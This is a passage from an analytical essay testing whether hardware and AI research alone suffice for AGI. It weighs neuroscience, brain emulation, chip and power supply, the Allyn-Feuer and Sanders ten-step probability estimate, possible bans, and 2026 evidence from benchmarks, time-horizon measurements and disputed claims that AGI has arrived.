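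Laboratories have already adopted part of this program. The environments that Barber and Denain describe let models learn from the results of their own actions, but people design the tasks and the graders, and most tasks are short. Long streams of real experience are harder to obtain because they take time to accumulate. A thousand copies of an agent that each work for a month gain 83 years of experience in total and can pool it in a way that human workers can't, but none of them will have seen how a decision turns out after ten years.

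## Neuroscience, brain emulation, energy, money and law

Data is the most likely third input, but people have proposed many others. Neuroscience, emulated people and biologically enhanced people could replace some of the AI research that ordinary researchers do. Nanotechnology, chip factories, electricity and money help supply the hardware. Peace and permissive laws are background conditions for using hardware and doing research.

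A substitute for research would count against Eth's claim that research is necessary. A supplier contributes only by providing hardware or research, so it doesn't count against necessity or sufficiency, though a shortage can keep a builder from getting enough of either input. A missing background condition can prevent AGI even when hardware and research are plentiful, so it counts against sufficiency, but only if "sufficient" means that somebody will build AGI rather than that somebody could.

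### What AI owes to brain science

In Eth's scheme, neuroscience replaces AI research on the neuromorphic path and in whole brain emulation. Both routes would produce AGI but not de novo AGI, so AI research is still necessary for de novo AGI by definition. The line between the de novo and neuromorphic paths depends on what counts as copying the brain, and some cases in the history of AI are hard to classify.

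One example is the convolutional network, the kind that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in one small part of the field of view. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network modeled on these cells in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits.

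These networks work well largely because of an assumption that contradicts the biology, that all detectors of one type are identical copies placed at different positions. A detector covering 5 × 5 pixels has 25 adjustable weights, so separate detectors at 10,000 positions would need 250,000 weights, while identical copies share the same 25. Real cells vary, and the ones Hubel and Wiesel measured responded to regions of many different shapes, between 4 and 10 degrees wide.

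Reinforcement learning has a similar history. One of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, calculates an error from two successive predictions. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the error is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from its present situation s, r is the reward it then receives, and V(s′) is the total it expects from the next situation. If it expected 4 points, receives 1 and now expects another 5, then δ is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, and it raises its estimate for the first situation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on such methods while modeling how animals learn that one signal predicts another. In 1997, about a decade after the algorithm was developed, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that the firing of neurons that release the chemical dopamine behaves much like δ.

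Later, AI research influenced biology. DeepMind researchers had found that programs learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. *Beyond Pavlov* (Harvard Gazette, 2020) describes how they and Harvard neurobiologists then shared data to look for the same scheme in dopamine neurons and found evidence of it in mice.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, made DeepMind's case for studying the brain. They argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs are probably intelligent, so it makes sense to examine the only one known to work. Brain science can suggest new methods and show which existing ones deserve more effort. Their examples include experience replay, in which a program stores moments from a game and learns from them again later. They trace it to theories about how two memory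 systems in the mammalian brain cooperate, but they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement".

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver, for example, would pass by building dams as real beavers do. Like Rodney Brooks, they expect matching animals' perception and movement to be most of the work, though AI has so far mostly developed other abilities first.

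The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman concluded from the same history that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Sutton and Barto published accounts of animal learning in 1981 and 1990 that drew on largely the same experiments. He argues that the second account differed because they had worked out the engineering problem in between. Gershman would rather use the brain as a check. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track. Hassabis and his colleagues also recommend this use.

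The two sides also disagree about transformers. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes them as strikingly unlike brains. They have no activity that continues from one moment to the next, and they keep track of word order by attaching position information to each word. Their "attention" mechanism multiplies two sets of activity together, which neurons could do only awkwardly. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts attention among neuroscience's contributions, because the cortex also directs its resources to what is relevant. This resemblance is too general to show that engineers needed to study the brain to invent attention.

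The 2026 paper, the newest case for neuroscience, came out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and program managers. Zador and colleagues write that current AI is weak at handling the physical world, continuing to learn after training, and using energy and data efficiently. They think these weaknesses are unlikely to disappear "through scaling alone". They may be right, but AI research that ignores the brain might also remove them. Neuroscience would be a third input only if AGI required some idea that people could get only by measuring brains, and nobody has identified such an idea. The record suggests that neuroscience is a useful source of ideas for AI research and a possible substitute for it.

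Copying the brain may not be an easy alternative either. Some people suggest imitating only its high-level functions, such as reasoning, without the biological detail. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) cites the neuroscientist Randal Koene's reply that this is like working out how a processor is built by watching it run five hand-picked programs.

### Emulated and enhanced researchers

Eth hoped that whole brain emulation would come before de novo AGI, because emulated people could then build de novo AGI more safely. Society could choose intelligent and ethical people to emulate and, with enough hardware, run them much faster than biological humans. Emulation would change who does the AI research, but the research would still be necessary. Emulation would also come too late to help build the first AGI of any kind, because an emulated person would already be an AGI.

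*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. It defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behavior, whereas a simulation only has to match the behavior. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

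So far, researchers have completed wiring diagrams only for small animals. The latest covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no rules for changing its connections, so it can't form memories, which an emulated scientist would need to do to be of much use for research.

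Mapping neurons cost about $16,500 each in the nematode worm *C. elegans* and about $100 each in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to around $100 billion. Much of the saving has to come from automating error correction, so better AI would help neuroscience a great deal. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion (cited in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

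A wiring diagram doesn't show how each connection behaves or how experience changes it. Eth argued that learning this requires nanoscale probes in a living brain, because much of the processing happens inside cells and involves some 200 less common signaling chemicals. Zanichelli and colleagues partly support him, reporting that no method yet records individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal, and that nobody can reliably infer what neurons do from their structure. But they also describe expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue so that ordinary light can reveal its connections and molecules. This might supply some of the detail without probes.

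*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with AI assistance, doubts that anyone could scan a living brain in enough detail, because no known channel could carry that much data out without damaging the tissue. The memo predicts that AGI will come before human emulation, which would then take roughly another year or more even with superintelligent help. Each emulated person would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of the synapses in memory. The memo expects 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. At 20,000 per person, these could run 2,000 people at normal speed, or only two at a thousand times normal speed if the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed.

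A Stanford project announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility. A model that predicts brain activity well would be a good simulation of the brain, but not necessarily an emulation.

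Biologically enhanced researchers would also add to research rather than replace it. Eth mentions nanoscale probes as a possible way to improve human thinking. Another proposal is to select embryos for genes associated with high test scores. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The child would need at least twenty years to become a researcher.

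### Chips, memory, electricity and money

Eth considered nanotechnology a major source of better hardware and expected materials such as carbon nanotubes to take over as silicon reached its limits. Nine years later, the leading AI chips are still made of silicon, although ordinary chipmaking already works at the scale of nanometers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, saw no real successor to the transistor and expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, mostly through better chip design. New materials may matter later, but recent growth in compute has not depended on them.

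A data center needs processors, memory and power together, so the scarcest of them sets the limit:

usable chips = min(processors, processors that the available memory can equip, power ÷ power per chip)

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling equipment. A one-gigawatt site can therefore run at most about 700,000 of them, even if its owner could buy more.

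In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied what would limit training runs by 2030 and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's, would probably be feasible. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production, where they expected the main limits to be high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does.

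Research can make up for a shortage of electricity, as it can for a shortage of chips. Cotra's median for a short-horizon neural network, 10³² FLOP, would take about 19,000 terawatt-hours on H100s running at their peak speed and rated power of 700 watts. That is more than half of the electricity the world generates in a year. With tenfold gains each year, which is Ho's best guess, the same result would now take about 19 gigawatt-hours, which is what 1,800 American homes use in a year.

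The brain shows that intelligence can take far less energy than training GPT-3 did. It uses about 20 watts, which adds up to 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Zador and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours.

Money pays for all these supplies, though new factories and power plants still take years to build. The 2021 model by Eth and colleagues divides a project's budget by the price of compute to calculate how much compute is available to it. For a large government project, it assumes a budget of about 1 percent of the richest country's output, comparable to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project. In the United States this would now be around $300 billion. The AI industry already invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Zador and colleagues, though many companies and products share the money. If investors withdrew, builders would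 have less hardware and fewer researchers, but they would lose no other technical ingredient.

### The ten-step estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten steps that they consider necessary and together sufficient for a target stricter than AGI. By 2043, AI and robots must be able to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, and companies must have deployed them widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed, then multiply the probabilities. The last column of the table sorts the steps by their relation to Eth's two inputs.

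| Step | Probability | Relation to Eth's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | AI research |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | AI research |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Both inputs |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Needed for physical work |
| Greatly expand chip and power production | 46% | Supply of hardware |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | Background condition |
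| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Background condition |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | Background condition |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | Background condition |
| Avoid derailment by depressions | 95% | Background condition |
| All ten | 0.4% | |

The first five probabilities multiply to 1.1 percent and the last five to 38 percent, so most of the pessimism concerns technology and production. Every item except robots is one of Eth's inputs, a supply of those inputs, or a background condition. AGI defined by thinking does not require robots, and it doesn't have to be cheap or widespread either. Removing the steps for running costs, robots and mass production, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the result to about 9 percent. This is only a rough adjustment, because the remaining probabilities are conditional on the removed steps having succeeded.

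The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the calculation was needlessly conjunctive, meaning that it requires success at every step even though success at one can make up for failure at another. For example, very efficient algorithms reduce the need for new factories. He illustrated the problem with the sum of five independent random numbers drawn from bell curves. The sum has a 50 percent chance of being above its average, but requiring every number to be above average would give an estimate of 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent.

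Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated part of this objection. Their probabilities are conditional, so they did not treat the steps as independent. They assume, for instance, that a world close to AGI would build factories and power plants much faster. Their estimate of running costs also lets better software offset weaker hardware. Sanders added that the 70 percent for war is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance that no war occurs. But a war or a chip shortage usually makes AGI slower or more expensive to build, and multiplying pass-or-fail steps represents such partial setbacks poorly.

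Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted progress in algorithms partly because a decade of work had not made a simulated worm crawl, and because developers of self-driving cars had repeatedly missed their deadlines. Models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviors, including basic locomotion, and Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

The estimate for running costs depends on how much computing a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second and gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need something within four orders of magnitude of that. Carlsmith's central estimate, 10¹⁵, is below even the low end of that wider range. One H100, which rents for a few dollars an hour, can reach 10¹⁵ at peak speed. If Carlsmith is right, hardware is already cheap enough for this step and only the software is missing.

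Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought chip production would be easy to expand if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A wafer yields about 60 processors the size of the H100's, so the 20 million AI chips sold before the end of 2025 required at least 300,000 wafers if most were about that size. Industry has therefore passed 100,000 wafers, but a billion is about 3,000 times more than it has used for these chips.

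No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since 2023, and no major government has banned AGI development. This is weak evidence against the last five estimates. If the risk were spread evenly over twenty years, a 38 percent chance of avoiding all five derailments would imply about an 84 percent chance of avoiding them for the first three and a half years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect regulation and war to become more likely as AGI approaches.

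### War and prohibition

A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced processors used in AI, would hinder AGI development mainly by cutting the supply of hardware. Chips from elsewhere could in principle make up the loss, so builders would be short of hardware itself, which is already one of Eth's inputs.

A ban is different because it can leave the chips and the knowledge in place and forbid people to combine them. Builders would need no additional technology, so they could resume work when the ban ended. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so.

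Research progress makes a ban that limits only compute harder to maintain. Suppose a law prohibited training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP while algorithms kept becoming ten times more efficient each year. If those gains held for smaller runs, after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a 10²⁷ FLOP run from when the law passed, and a company could do it in a week with a few thousand H100s. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research as well.

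## What the systems built so far show

The AI systems of late 2026 are a partial test of Eth's claim. Companies built them with more hardware and research than anyone had before, and with almost no help from brain scanning or nanotechnology. They also used an enormous amount of human writing, code and expert instruction. If one of these systems is AGI, then hardware, research and existing human data are sufficient together. That would not show that hardware and research are sufficient alone, because nobody has built such a system without the data. If none of them is AGI, Eth's claim could still be true, since more hardware or research might succeed.

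### What would count as a pass

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn the idea of AGI into a test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The test covers ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI must score all 100 to count as AGI. Physical skills are not tested.

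| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that could retain nothing between sessions would lose only 10 points, though many people would hesitate to call it generally intelligent. The objection doesn't affect the pass mark of 100 percent, which a system with a zero for memory would miss whatever memory's weight. But it does mean that GPT-5's score of 57 percent may not put it more than halfway to AGI. The scores are from October 2025 and predate the strongest current models.

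Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a similar list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They suggested testing AI systems on each faculty, using tasks kept secret from developers, and reporting a profile of each system's strengths and weaknesses.

Other definitions emphasize learning or work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company gave no GDPval score for Astra, the model it released in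 September. It is therefore unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition.

### Mathematics, software and forecasting

The most impressive result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data.

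Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a similar division of work in November's other results in mathematics and physics. People still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the output. Some of them had little training. One, a 16-year-old high school student, solved open problems in combinatorics with an AI system that she ran from her laptop.

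Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In software, Genewein and colleagues cite the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Translation is an unusually well-specified task, since the old program shows exactly what the new one must do, but this job would once have taken a team much longer.

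Forecasting provides a different kind of evidence because no proof checker or test suite can grade a prediction when the forecaster makes it. Ben Wilson reported for the forecasting site Metaculus that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. That is a statistical tie, whereas the gap was 20 points in spring 2025. Forecasting requires weighing vague and conflicting evidence, so this is some reason to think the systems' abilities extend beyond problems with checkable answers. However, the questions do eventually have definite answers, and someone other than the bots wrote them.

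These successes also came from several systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting one model with what several have done. That warning matters if AGI has to be a single program, but less so under the definition that Eth and his colleagues used in 2021, which allowed machines to reach the human level together.

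### Learning an unfamiliar game

Until recently, slow learning was one of the clearest differences between AI and people. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in late March 2026. The table shows how quickly that changed, using later scores from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

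| Model | Common setup | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the common setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the notes alone. But people who play the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the second setup arguably gives a fairer comparison with people.

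Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than humans even after it could finish the games.

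So AI can now pick up a new skill from a little practice, though this result covers small games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it plans to release a harder test in early 2027 that requires coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers think Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimization of its prompts. This is a weak explanation for its ARC-AGI-3 score, because Astra scored more than sixty times as high as the models from the spring even in the common setup, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface.

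Hardware does not account for all of this progress. On ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. The best entry in the previous year's contest had scored 24.03 percent on the private leaderboard. The public and private puzzles may differ in difficulty, but the model is thousands of times smaller than language models of GPT-5's generation, so most of its score must come from good methods.

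### Reliability, judgment and memory

In November, METR extended its measurements of AI's time horizon to much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If this trend continued, models could finish tasks that take a person a working year about 20 months later.

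These horizons assume a 50 percent success rate, which few employers would accept. In September, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reported that Astra could complete 12-hour tasks alone with 50 percent reliability, but only 70-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. If Astra were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, it would reach 80 percent on tasks of nearly four hours, so it must fail at some short tasks for reasons other than their length. Both figures have probably risen since then, but users who need dependable work will still get much less from a model than its headline figure suggests.

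Models struggle more with vague tasks than with long ones. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, where reinforcement learning lacks a quick, reliable score.

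Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI found the same weakness when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop is weak evidence because many new shops run by people also lose money, but Hong tested the best available models on ordinary professional work.

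The most basic shortfall is in learning on the job. An employee gets better at a job over a year, but a model's parameters usually stay the same after training, however long it works. Huxiu points out that Astra invented a compact notation for each game it played in ARC-AGI-3 and then discarded it, so it carried nothing over from one game to the next. Better software can make up for part of this. The paper that won first prize in this year's ARC contest describes software that gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search that record with code.

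Whether such records can replace real learning is uncertain. Rereading good notes helps with facts and decisions, but a person who has only read notes about negotiating is still a beginner. Developing a better learning method would count as AI research, but years of practice in real workplaces would not.

Physical work is a weaker test of AGI than these. Some proposed tests require it, such as Steve Wozniak's challenge to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. But Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure mental abilities.

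### What researchers expect from scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers, most of them academics, for a March 2025 report. According to Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

This result is compatible with Eth's claim. The survey question was what more computing would add if research stayed at the methods of the day, whereas Eth's claim allows both inputs to grow. A researcher who expects AGI to need one more idea as important as the transformer would answer "very unlikely" and could still agree with him. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said in 2024 that the industry's concentration on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. His complaint is that research went in the wrong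 direction, which makes good research more important.

Progress since the survey also doesn't show whether the majority was right. Since 2025, companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning and taught models to reason at length. Some respondents may have counted this as scaling the approaches they knew, and others as a new approach.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked more directly about the separate inputs. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Some of them had to imagine that the past decade had seen only half as much of one input: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding or progress in algorithms. They judged that each of the five had a substantial effect on the pace of AI. The inputs overlap, since funding pays for researchers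 and chips, and researchers produce the algorithms. Because the question was about halving an input rather than removing it, the answers can show that data sped AI up but not that AGI requires it.

The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. The AAAI survey sampled different people, but the two sets of results are compatible. Many researchers seem to doubt that existing methods will be enough but still expect AI research to find methods that are.

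### Who says that AGI has arrived

When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced Astra in September, he said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. He later added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both companies profit from the belief that AGI is here, and AGI Society points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. At about the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

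Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two objections to calling Astra AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would disqualify Astra if AGI requires all human abilities, but not if it requires only most of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks nobody can establish that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to measure it against. Her argument applies equally to confident claims that Astra is not AGI.

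Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a coauthor of the Hendrycks definition, suspects that Astra, like earlier models, does best where answers can be checked. In late 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet based on ten varied tasks, and they regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality. On the day Astra was released, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. That count may already be too low, because two of the tasks, mastering an unfamiliar video game and turning written proofs into a form that computers can check, are close to things Astra has done.

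Two veterans of AGI research disagree with Brockman for other reasons. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. That standard concerns how a system becomes intelligent, and a model could fail it and still match people at everything. Ben Goertzel complains that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The second complaint is more relevant because AGI only has to match people.

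Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI was built years ago. He separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. He counts the first large language models as general, though they were barely articulate, because predicting text requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. On his view, Eth's two inputs, hardware and research, together with human text, had reached the necessary levels by about 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Hendrycks and colleagues also require human-level ability, and by that standard the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP used to train GPT-5 was still too little with the methods of 2025.
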